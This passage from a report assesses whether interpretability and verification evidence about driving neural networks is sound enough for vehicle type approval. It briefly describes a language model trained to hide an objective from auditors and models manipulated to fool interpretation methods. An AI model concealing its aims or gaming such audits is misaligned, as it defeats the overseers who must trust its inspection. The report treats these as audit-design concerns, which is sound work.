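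A monitor trained on examples of failure did much better, with a rating of 0.868 from VAD's activations. But a monitor given only the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924. Adding the activations to those inputs did not help, and the rating was then 0.917.

One objection is that a monitor given the planned path has an unfair advantage, because the path helps to define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with failures that depend on information the path-based monitor was not given. For planned paths that touched the edge of the road, the path-based monitor still did better, scoring 0.818 against 0.780 for the activation-based monitor. For paths that passed within a metre of another road user, both scored about 0.70. The researchers studied only two networks, with simple monitors and recorded driving, so a better monitor might still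 extract information from the activations that the path does not provide.

In October, *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reported better results for activations. The researchers ran three policies in a simulator and trained a monitor to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route up to two seconds ahead. The monitor assigns a risk score to each of the policy's internal representations of road users, the car itself and the road, then combines the scores so that one very dangerous item can dominate. For one policy, it reached a rating of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that looks for sudden changes in the car's plans and controls.

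The practical difference was smaller. The activation-based monitor warned of 49.7 per cent of failures, and the simpler monitor warned of 50.5 per cent. The activation-based monitor's warnings came an average of 1.4 seconds before the failure, or about 20 metres of travel at 50 km/h. The simpler monitor's warnings came about 0.15 seconds later.

Each monitor could raise a false alarm in up to 5 per cent of frames. At 20 frames a second, that averages up to one false alarm per second of normal driving, too many for a car to brake at each one, though many would presumably come in bursts. The researchers also set the alarm threshold for this comparison using the test routes themselves, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

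The two studies are compatible. None of the three rival monitors that Liang and colleagues describe was trained on the car's motion and planned path, the combination that beat the activations in Advani and colleagues' study. Liang and colleagues predicted failures while the policy was driving, which are closer to what an authority cares about than disagreement with a human driver. Researchers should now train a path-based monitor on the same simulated failures. Until then, a manufacturer that wants credit for reading activations should have to show that its monitor beats one that doesn't use them.

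*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movements of other road users and hand control to a fallback system if the two conflict. An authority can test such a monitor without access to the policy's network.

### What an assessor could do with the findings

The driving policies these researchers examined are research models. Industry took part mainly through suppliers. Motzkus works for AUMOVIO, and one of Advani's co-authors works for Bosch North America. Two of the groups trained their policies on recordings provided by Waymo. A manufacturer could repeat the experiments, but it would have to run them on its own network.

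| Finding | Claim it supports | What an assessor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Car ahead" features influence GTRS's traffic-light score (Motzkus and Bernhard) | One scoring head uses the information. The effect on driving is unknown. | Test red lights with no car, a stopped car and a moving car ahead. |
| Removing iPAD's rear camera leaves its features unchanged (Motzkus and Bernhard) | The model does not use the camera in the scenes tested. | Blank the camera and compare paths, especially for lane changes. |
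| Switching off three features raises GTRS's score (Motzkus and Bernhard) | The intervention changes the driving. Whether these features are special is unknown. | Ask for the same test with random features, and check the loss of progress. |
| Features reveal the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes (Gagvani and colleagues) | The information is present, as one would expect of an input. | Very little. |
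| Edited lights and signs change features and paths (Gagvani and colleagues) | The planner responds to these objects in some scenes. | Repeat the edits in many scenes and count how often the car stops. |
| Features' responses to images match their effects on braking in 61 per cent of cases (Gagvani and colleagues) | Weak evidence that the features carry the reason to stop. | Reject claims about a feature's effect that rest only on what activates it. |
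| Predictions come late in near-collisions (*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*) | The probe cannot find the information in time. | Add tests with sudden cut-ins. |
| Switching off event-related features makes a robot fail more often than switching off random ones (Jin and colleagues) | The robot policy uses these features when it acts. | Use the design as a model for experiments on driving policies. |
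| Activations predict failures (Advani and colleagues; Liang and colleagues) | The information is present. Its value beyond the planned path is disputed. | Require a comparison with a monitor that sees only motion and path. |

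## Whether findings about internals are sound enough to rely on

Findings about a driving policy's internals can already be sound enough to help an assessor decide what to test, but not yet to show that the policy contains no dangerous mechanism. Most studies that check the methods behind such findings use language models, which researchers have examined for longer than driving policies. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), probes and interventions work on activations in the same way in both, so the weaknesses found in language models probably carry over to driving policies, although the exact figures may not.

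### What an autoencoder leaves out

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that it reproduces. A high share does not show that the SAE has found the features the network uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the true features from artificial activations. They made each sample by adding together about 20 of 3,200 invented features, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. The most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. Four types of SAE each reproduced 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

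All four recovered mainly the most common features, because an SAE gains very little in training by representing a rare one. For a driving policy, a car ahead would be a common feature and a burning flare on the road a rare one. An SAE might therefore describe ordinary driving well but have no features for emergencies.

The missing part can matter in ordinary cases too. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced part of every layer of a small language model with an approximation made of sparse features. The altered model's first choice of next word matched the original's on only about half the prompts.

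Jin and colleagues' method keeps an experiment close to the original network by leaving the unexplained remainder in place, but it does not explain that remainder. A linear probe is a better option, but only for hazards that someone has already thought of. To detect flares, for example, engineers can train a probe on as many labelled pictures of them as they can collect or simulate, even if flares are rare on the road.

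### Features that change with the random seed

A setting called the seed determines the random numbers that SAE training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed between runs. The SAEs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

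The size of the SAE also matters because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a feature in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one. For example, a "traffic light" feature might split into separate features for near and distant lights, and switching off one of them would have a smaller effect than switching off the original.

Circuits have a similar problem. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The paper proposes circuits with stability guarantees, which would help two laboratories reach the same answer, though that answer could still be wrong.

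Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results for SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space from run to run. The SAEs had apparently divided up that region in different ways, which is less worrying than if they had found different noise on every run.

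These results are a good reason to rely only on features that reappear across many seeds. But the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18 per cent of the text compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. A rare feature can have a small average effect on ordinary text and still have a large effect when it matters. Removing a "flare" feature, for example, would hardly change a driving policy's average score, even if the policy relied on that feature when flares were present.

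### Several explanations that all fit

Even a repeatable result may be only one of several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 "perfect" circuits, which still gave the right answers after the rest of the network was removed. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of one very simple network.

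The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Passing every intervention test therefore did not establish which algorithm the network used.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks, which is mildly encouraging for driving policies because they perform many tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that they studied toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

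However, approval need not depend on finding the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the system. Suppose 50 explanations of a driving policy fit all the experiments. If in all 50 the colour of the traffic light determines whether the car stops, the manufacturer can rely on that and ignore the differences. But if in some of them the deciding factor is the car ahead, the manufacturer needs a test for which the explanations predict different results.

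Researchers who test circuit-finding methods have moved in the same direction. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) evaluates these methods on language models with published circuits and on partly artificial models whose computations are known. It compares circuits by the behaviour they reproduce, without assuming the published circuit is the best.

### Names that promise too much

A feature's label is only a hypothesis, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a wrong one. One feature of a language model had been labeled as responding to third-person singular verbs, but sentences written to match that label did not activate it. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

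A feature's name can also fit all the examples and still be unreliable, because the feature may not respond to similar passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages like those that had activated a feature, then counted how many of the new passages also activated it. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as clearly interpretable, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth. Poor passages do not explain these failures. People compared a sample of the new passages with the originals, and rated 79 per cent of those that had not activated the feature as indistinguishable, against 83 per cent of those that had.

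Only about 6 per cent of the clearly interpretable features performed this poorly, so most names held up. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out the rarest features, for which they could not collect 15 examples. They also found that larger SAEs did worse on average.

One cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. A "red light" feature might be inactive at red arrows because the SAE has a separate "red arrow" feature. An engineer who switched off the "red light" feature would see the car still stop at red arrows, and might wrongly conclude that the policy was reacting to something other than the signal. Barez and colleagues describe checking for this by comparing the feature with a linear probe trained on the same concept and looking for inputs where only the probe responds.

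Wrongly named features are easier to detect in driving than in language, because a simulator can produce thousands of frames in which the state of the traffic light is known. A manufacturer that calls a feature "red light" should report how often it is active when the light is red and when the light is not red. If the feature is inactive at a tenth of red lights, an assessor can take that into account, and those cases are worth testing on the car.

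### Interventions that create unnatural states

Forcing a feature to a chosen value can create a combination of activations that no camera image would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that common interventions often do this. The network may then give the expected answer through connections it never uses in normal operation.

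In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) deliberately added hidden pathways to four language models. They made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then ran 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which interventions had worked only because of them.

The worst results came from interventions trained to change the model's answer. In one task, whenever the hidden pathways produced visibly unusual activity, they supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 per cent of successes. The usual safeguard is to measure how far the altered activations lie from natural ones, but in that task two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying the false successes.

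Liu and Chen propose a better check. They limit activity in later layers to the range seen in normal runs and measure how much of the effect survives. The check worked well when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of intervention on one task. The researchers had made this case deliberately hard by barring the intervention from using the directions that normally carry the information.

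A manufacturer can reduce the risk by using activation patching, which takes a feature's value from a real frame, and by checking that editing the picture has the same effect. An experiment that only raises a feature far above its normal value is weaker evidence.

### When simpler methods do as well

Some of the most damaging evidence against SAEs comes from Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there tested whether SAE features could detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises.

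The team then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and this probe also did significantly worse. The SAE had apparently discarded information that the task required. As a result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as one tool among others. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team has also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now favours work it can validate on concrete tasks.

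*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, 2025) reports a similar result for probing more generally. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results.

Comparisons with random baselines also cast doubt on whether a high score shows that an SAE has found what a model learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part kept at or close to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to make targeted changes to the model's knowledge. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing,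 had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models.

A high interpretability score is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found what a driving policy learned. The manufacturer should repeat the analysis on a copy of the policy with random weights and submit both scores. This takes little extra work, and if the scores are similar, an assessor can ignore both.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in the training data. The harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned the formatting instead of the harm. A driving policy has the same kind of fault if it relies on the car ahead instead of the traffic light. SAEs worked well enough for finding this flaw, but Kantamneni found such flaws with simpler methods too.

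### What formal verification proves

Formal verification, which is part of the DeepCert method in Hawkins's stop-sign example, uses a network's weights to produce a proof instead of an interpretation. The user specifies a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and the software tries to prove that

f(x) is in Y for every x in X

where f is the network. X contains infinitely many inputs, so no amount of testing could establish this.

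The most successful tools use bound propagation. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2a − b + 1), where a lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and b between 0.5 and 0.6. The smallest possible result is 0.4 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.8, and the largest is 0.8 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.3. The software passes this range to the next layer and continues to the output. The ranges tend to become too wide because this calculation doesn't account for any dependence between a and b. If the final range is too wide to prove anything, the software divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

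Researchers compare these tools every year, most recently in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, so further progress may be quick.

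The problems are still far from a driving policy:

| Network | Size | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | The advice is right throughout a range of flight situations. |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | The answer stays the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. |
| Object detector | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still identifies the object after a small change to the image. |
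| Traffic-sign recognition | Images of up to 64 by 64 pixels, mostly two-valued weights | The sign's label survives small changes to the pixels. |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 input values. |

The size of the input region matters as much as the size of the network. VGG-16 is large, for example, but some of its problems concern a single pixel. Networks that tolerate larger changes also tend to be less accurate. In one set of classifiers for small pictures, a network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 was right 84 per cent of the time, while one of the same design trained for 8/255 was right only 57 per cent of the time.

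The proofs depend on software that can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but a car's computer rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold in the car.

### A proof about steering in fog

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering. They trained four small networks in a simulator to keep a car in its lane at 20 miles an hour. At each position on the road, they took one picture in clear weather and one in fog, at night or with a low sun, and blended the two:

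x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier then calculated how far the steering could move for any value of s. The method is fast because s is a single unknown that replaces thousands of pixel values. On one road, it covered 133 positions within minutes. Testing every combination of ten fog strengths across those positions would take 10^133 drives.

To decide how much movement was safe, Ghalan and colleagues used the distance y that a car drifts sideways when a steering error δ lasts for T seconds:

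y = v²T²δ / (2L)

Here v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The car had 67 centimetres to spare on each side, which allowed a steering error of about 0.84 degrees. One policy's largest error occurred at an intermediate level of degradation, so the policy would have passed a check that used only the clear and fully degraded pictures. Catching such an error is an advantage over testing, and a result like this belongs in a safety case.

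The proof applies only to blended pictures, and real light fog may not look like a mixture of clear air and dense fog. It also covers each picture separately. Extending it to the whole drive depends on T, which the researchers fitted to simulated driving on one of the roads. They excluded junctions, and they left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

The networks were also tiny. The smallest took in about 7,000 numbers per picture, compared with about three million for GTRS. Ghalan and colleagues kept their networks small because larger ones take more computation to verify. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that formal verification of end-to-end driving policies is much less developed than benchmark testing.

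The hardest obstacle is describing the inputs, and faster tools would not remove it. Nobody can write down the set of all camera images that contain a red light, so nobody can use a verifier to prove that the car stops for all of them. One group of problems in the competition partly avoids this by using a second network to generate pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then checks a distance estimate for every picture that this network can produce within a small range of settings. The value of the proof therefore depends on the generator, and a generator trained on ordinary traffic will not produce the strange scene that causes a crash.

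### Finding a fault and ruling one out

The weaknesses of SAEs and interventions matter much less when engineers use these methods to look for faults. Suppose an analysis of a policy suggests 50 possible faults, of which only five are real. The engineers test all 50 in simulation, find the five, and lose some time on the other 45. The evidence for each fault is the failed test, so it holds even if the SAE was unstable or the feature had the wrong name. The main danger is that engineers spend so much time on poor leads that they neglect better ones.

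Ruling a fault out depends on how much the method misses. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the policy has a certain kind of fault, and d the probability that the search would find such a fault if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

If p is 20 per cent and a search that detects nine out of ten faults finds nothing, the probability of a fault drops to about 2 per cent. If the search detects only one in ten, the probability drops only to 18 per cent, so the manufacturer has learned almost nothing. Nobody knows the detection rate, d, for driving policies, but Korznikov and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could be very low for mechanisms that are rarely active.

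A verifier has no such gap within the set of inputs it covers, but it gives no information about inputs outside that set. Neither approach can currently show that a full driving policy has no dangerous mechanism.

### Which claims pass today

A suspicion that leads to a test passes easily, even if it comes from a single SAE with doubtful labels.

A claim that a policy's activations contain some piece of information can also be sound enough to rely on, and a linear probe is the best tool for testing it. When manufacturers have labelled examples, Google DeepMind's evidence gives them little reason to use an SAE feature as a detector instead.

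Regulators could accept the claim that a policy uses the information, but only for the kinds of scene that the researchers tested. The effect should appear with several seeds, exceed the effect of random features, and match the effect of editing the image. These conditions are demanding but practical, since they mostly require repeating the same experiment. The published work on driving policies does not yet meet them.

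A claim about the main cause of a behavior needs all of this and a fair sample of the operational design domain. Such a claim could be sound enough to rely on for a behavior as narrow as stopping at red lights, provided that the manufacturer also tests the rival explanations on the road. Nobody has published such a case for a driving policy.

The claims that nothing else matters and that no dangerous mechanism exists are not sound enough to rely on. A manufacturer that needs a proof would do better to seek one for something smaller than the policy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* predicts that practical systems will need additional mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner while it drives. If such a mechanism is a fixed rule or a network with a few thousand neurons, current tools may be able to prove that it brakes whenever its inputs indicate an obstacle within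 a certain distance. Testing would still be needed to check whether those inputs are correct.

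## Whether an authority could check the evidence and keep it current

An approval authority could check a finding about a driving policy's internals if the manufacturer let the authority's assessors run the network and change its activations. EU rules already allow inspection of a manufacturer's confidential analyses, but they do not clearly cover the network itself, and they do not require assessors to know anything about machine learning. A finding that passes the check may stop being true when the manufacturer retrains the policy.

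### What an assessor would need

A manufacturer might claim that its policy stops at red lights mainly because it detects the light, and report that ablating the red-light features removes 80 per cent of the stops. How much of this a technical service can check depends on what the manufacturer gives it.

| What the service receives | What it can check |
|---|---|
| A written report | Whether the argument is consistent and the controls are adequate |
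| Recorded activations and the matching frames | Whether the activations contain information about the light |
| A way to run the network and change its activations | Whether the policy uses that information, and how much depends on it |
| The weights and the training data | All of this with methods of its own choice, and whether the test frames were also used in training |

Recording GTRS's 2.1 million activations per frame at two bytes each takes about 420 gigabytes for 100,000 frames, which fits on an ordinary disk. But the service cannot test the 80 per cent figure from recordings alone. It has to change activations and see what the car would have done, which requires running the network.

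The manufacturer does not have to hand over the weights for this. It could keep the network on its own computers, accept frames and instructions from the service (for example, to set a certain feature to its average) and return the planned paths. The service would then have to confirm that the car uses the same network, which it could do by running the same frames through a production car's computer and comparing the paths.

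An experiment with a language model suggests that auditors' access affects what they can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. However, four teams is a small sample, and the successful teams could search the training data as well as the network, so the weights alone might not have been enough.

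### What the rules let an authority see

Under the European Commission's 2022 rules for automated driving, a manufacturer gives the authority an application form and a formal documentation package. The manufacturer holds confidential material and analysis data itself, but must open them for inspection, for example at its engineering offices, and keep them for ten years after it stops producing the vehicle type.

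An analysis of a network would fit best in the confidential part. That part supports the manufacturer's account of how the ADS avoids hazards, and it must cover the "decision making process". The authority may inspect the manufacturer's analytical methods during the approval and afterwards. It must also spot-check that the safety argument is logical and that the ADS implements it.

Two other provisions in the same rules are related to evidence about a policy's internals. The manufacturer must list every input variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. For a network that takes in millions of pixel values, the manufacturer could only do this sensor by sensor, but even that could reveal that a model ignores a sensor, as iPAD ignored its rear camera. Assessors must also check how the ADS reacts to a fault in any of its units by applying the signals that the fault would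 produce. Ablation is a similar experiment on a much smaller part of the system, so assessors should find the idea familiar.

Inspecting an analysis is still different from repeating it, and a manufacturer could argue that "analysis data" means its tables and reports, not the network. But the evidence has to satisfy the authority. If the manufacturer lets nobody reproduce the 80 per cent figure it wants credit for, the authority can disregard the figure. The authority has much less power over a manufacturer that makes no claim about internals.

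A carmaker that buys its driving policy from a specialist may not have the weights either. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 requires manufacturers to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing the ADS, including suppliers, so that their safety management meets the rules. Such an arrangement could give assessors the right to examine the network at the supplier's offices, although the amendment does not require this.

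### Secrecy and its cost

Manufacturers have good reason to guard the weights. A competitor with a copy could study the policy or continue training it without paying for the original training. Technical services also work for competing carmakers. On-site inspection avoids much of this risk, and vehicle regulators have used it before. Under UN Regulation No. 155 on cybersecurity (reproduced on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), a manufacturer may keep additional material itself if it makes that material available for inspection at the time of approval.

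However, the approving authority may hold no copy of what its assessors saw. Other countries can ask for the information behind its decision, but they would receive the assessors' conclusions without the network or the activations. To repeat the experiment, they would need the manufacturer's cooperation.

AI companies tried similar compromises in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic could redact what the team published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI gave outsiders narrower access. Six evaluators are to work there for four months under "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot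 Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access the company's chief executive had promised.

An approval authority is in a stronger position than these evaluators because it can refuse approval. It can also reach a decision without publishing anything, so redaction need not weaken its own assessment. But foreign authorities, much like METR's readers, would have the conclusions without most of the evidence. Vehicle regulators could at least obtain the right, as METR and Apollo Research both did, to state publicly what limits a company placed on their work.

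### Who would do the checking

Access is of little use to an assessor who cannot tell a good analysis from a bad one. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Like UN Regulation No. 157, the European Commission's rules require assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the predecessor of ISO 21448. Assessors must also understand how these standards relate to cybersecurity, and show their competence with qualifications or training records. An engineer can meet these requirements without having trained a neural network. The 2026 amendment did not change them.

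UN Regulation No. 155 requires approval authorities and their technical services to have staff with appropriate cybersecurity skills and knowledge of risk assessment for vehicles. Regulators could easily write a similar requirement for machine learning, but authorities would then have to compete with carmakers and AI companies to hire qualified people.

There is little direct evidence of what skills assessors have now. The UK and Germany have told the UN that authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. Regulators have not settled what qualifications assessors need even for simulation, a much older technique; GlobalAutoRegs lists this among the outstanding issues from a UN workshop on virtual testing. Some technical services may still have the necessary skills, since a large inspection company may employ machine-learning specialists even though no rule requires it to.

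An assessor also needs narrower skills than a researcher. The assessor has to notice that a study lacks a random-feature control, or that a probe's test frames come from the same drives as its training frames, but does not have to invent a new kind of sparse autoencoder. An authority could test assessors by giving them several analyses, some with deliberate mistakes, and counting how many mistakes they find.

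The evaluator's independence is a separate problem. Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but technical services are usually paid by the manufacturer whose vehicle they assess, which is an old weakness of type approval. The payment matters more for evidence about a policy's internals than for a track test, because other people can repeat a track test on a car they have bought but cannot buy access to the network.

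### Whether two services would agree

A second service that runs the manufacturer's own code on the same network and frames should get the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences. Rerunning the code can expose an invented result or a reporting mistake, but it repeats every choice the manufacturer made. The check is stronger if the second service starts again with its own frames and SAE.

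The two services would then probably find different features, because features depend heavily on the random seed, but they could still agree about the policy. Suppose each trains five SAEs, selects the red-light features by the same written rule, and measures what percentage of stops disappear. If one obtains between 74 and 83 per cent and the other between 70 and 81, their findings agree, even if hardly any of their features match. If the second service obtains between 30 and 75 per cent, the manufacturer's 80 per cent was probably luck or a favourable choice. A safety case should therefore report the range over many seeds, and the authority should judge the lower end.

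Testing laboratories already work this way with physical measurements. EU law holds technical services that carry out tests to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for laboratories, which requires them to validate their methods, estimate measurement uncertainty and compare results with other laboratories. Several services could analyse the same research policy, such as GTRS, whose developers have no trade secrets to protect. The spread of their results would give authorities a first estimate of how uncertain such an analysis is.

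Mutual recognition makes disagreement between authorities a problem, because a manufacturer can choose where to apply. If one authority gives full credit for an analysis that five others would reject, manufacturers have a reason to apply there.

Regulation No. 155 has a procedure for this problem. Before an authority grants its first cybersecurity approval, it must share its assessment methods and criteria with the other authorities, and it must do so again whenever it updates them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it must upload them at least 14 days before the approval to DETA, a database which holds about 153,300 approvals from 23 authorities. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. They couldn't repeat an analysis of a network in two weeks, but they could notice if the method had no control for random features. The authority can share the method without revealing any weights.

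A proposal for automated lane keeping would go further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an authority would have to notify the receiving countries at least 30 days before granting an approval that covers their territory, and those countries could review it and start a dispute. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations oppose compulsory notice but would support sharing some safety documents. Their concern about delay is understandable, but an objection to internal evidence would do far less harm before approval than after thousands of cars have been sold.

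GlobalAutoRegs describes the draft guidance for the new UN rules as a way to harmonise practice among authorities and inspection bodies. The guidance would therefore be a good place to set out a common method of analysis, once a good enough one exists.

### Choosing the favourable analysis

A manufacturer can mislead an authority without reporting a single false number. It chooses the method, the layer, the size of the SAE and the frames, and it can keep trying until the result looks good. Suppose a team examines four layers with five sizes of SAE, making 20 analyses, and each has a 5 per cent chance of supporting the claim by luck. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would support it is

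1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Analyses of the same network are not independent, so the real figure would differ. But an assessor who sees only the successful analysis cannot tell how many others the team discarded. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing only the final version of an AI model misses problems that arise earlier in development.

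The usual remedy in medicine is pre-registration, in which researchers file their plan before they collect results. A manufacturer could file the layer, the number of seeds, the rule for naming features, the frames and the result that would count against its claim. This would prevent it from changing the plan afterwards, but because it has the network, it could still run the analysis privately before filing.

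The authority can make rehearsal much less useful by choosing some of the details itself. The manufacturer would first deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the policy's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The authority would then choose the random seeds and a layer from an agreed list. Because the result would have to hold for whatever the authority picked, the manufacturer would find it hard to get one by selecting favourable seeds or layers.

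Hidden test frames help for the same reason, but they are harder to provide for cars than for chatbots. A driving policy is built for images from its own cameras in their exact positions, so the authority would have to record new drives with the manufacturer's car or create frames in a simulator set up for that car. The authority would also need new frames for later applications, since the manufacturer would see the old ones when running the network on them.

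A worse possibility is that the manufacturer trains the policy to look right to assessors. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, while their accuracy hardly fell. A manufacturer could reward a policy in training for having a clear "red light" feature at the layer that assessors usually examine. It might do so in good faith, to make the policy easier to understand. The feature could then be easy to read while the car still followed the vehicle ahead instead of responding to the light.

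Interventions guard against features that exist only for show better than probes do, because removing such a feature doesn't change the car's path. Testing how the car drives at a red light is better still.

Planted faults can test the whole procedure, including the people who carry it out. A third party could make 20 copies of a policy and train a fault into ten of them, such as ignoring red lights beside a certain poster. The assessors would analyse all 20 without knowing which were faulty. The ten sound copies matter as well, because a team that reports a fault in everything would otherwise get full marks. If the team finds all ten faults and raises no false alarms, the calculation used earlier for school buses gives the lowest detection rate d still compatible with that result:

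d^10 = 0.05, so d ≈ 0.74

So even a perfect score is compatible with missing a quarter of such faults, and it applies only to the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. The score would still give authorities a number, which they don't have now.

### When an update needs a new approval

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, governs software updates. It requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying software versions, assessing each update and installing it safely. An authority audits these procedures and certifies them for up to three years. According to the copy of the regulation on Glama, a manufacturer applying for approval of a vehicle type must submit this certificate and a representative vehicle.

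Before each update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether the update will affect a type-approved system, including whether it changes a parameter on which an approval was based, or adds or alters a function. If it does neither, the manufacturer can release it without asking the authority. If it does either, the authority decides whether to extend the existing approval, perhaps after more tests, or require a new one. The car has a readable software identification number for each regulation, which changes when an update leads to an extension or a new approval.

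The European Commission's rules for automated driving use such a number too. A unit's identification must change if new software alters the unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to add provisions on software identification and updates to 13 UN Regulations. The proposal would also require manufacturers to tell technical services which hardware and software affect performance.

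These rules work well when an update changes something that an approval records. But they have the same gap as the UN's considerations on AI. Ablating the red-light features might remove 80 per cent of the stops before retraining and only 30 per cent after it. If the car still passes every test, a manufacturer could record in good faith that the update has no effect on the approval.

The answer changes if the safety case included the 80 per cent figure, because the update has then undermined a claim that the approval partly relied on, and the manufacturer would have to tell the authority. A company that relies on such a finding therefore has to repeat the analysis after every relevant retraining, while a competitor that never examined its network's internals has no such duty. Authorities could reduce this disadvantage by asking every manufacturer how it knows that old test results still apply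 to a retrained policy.

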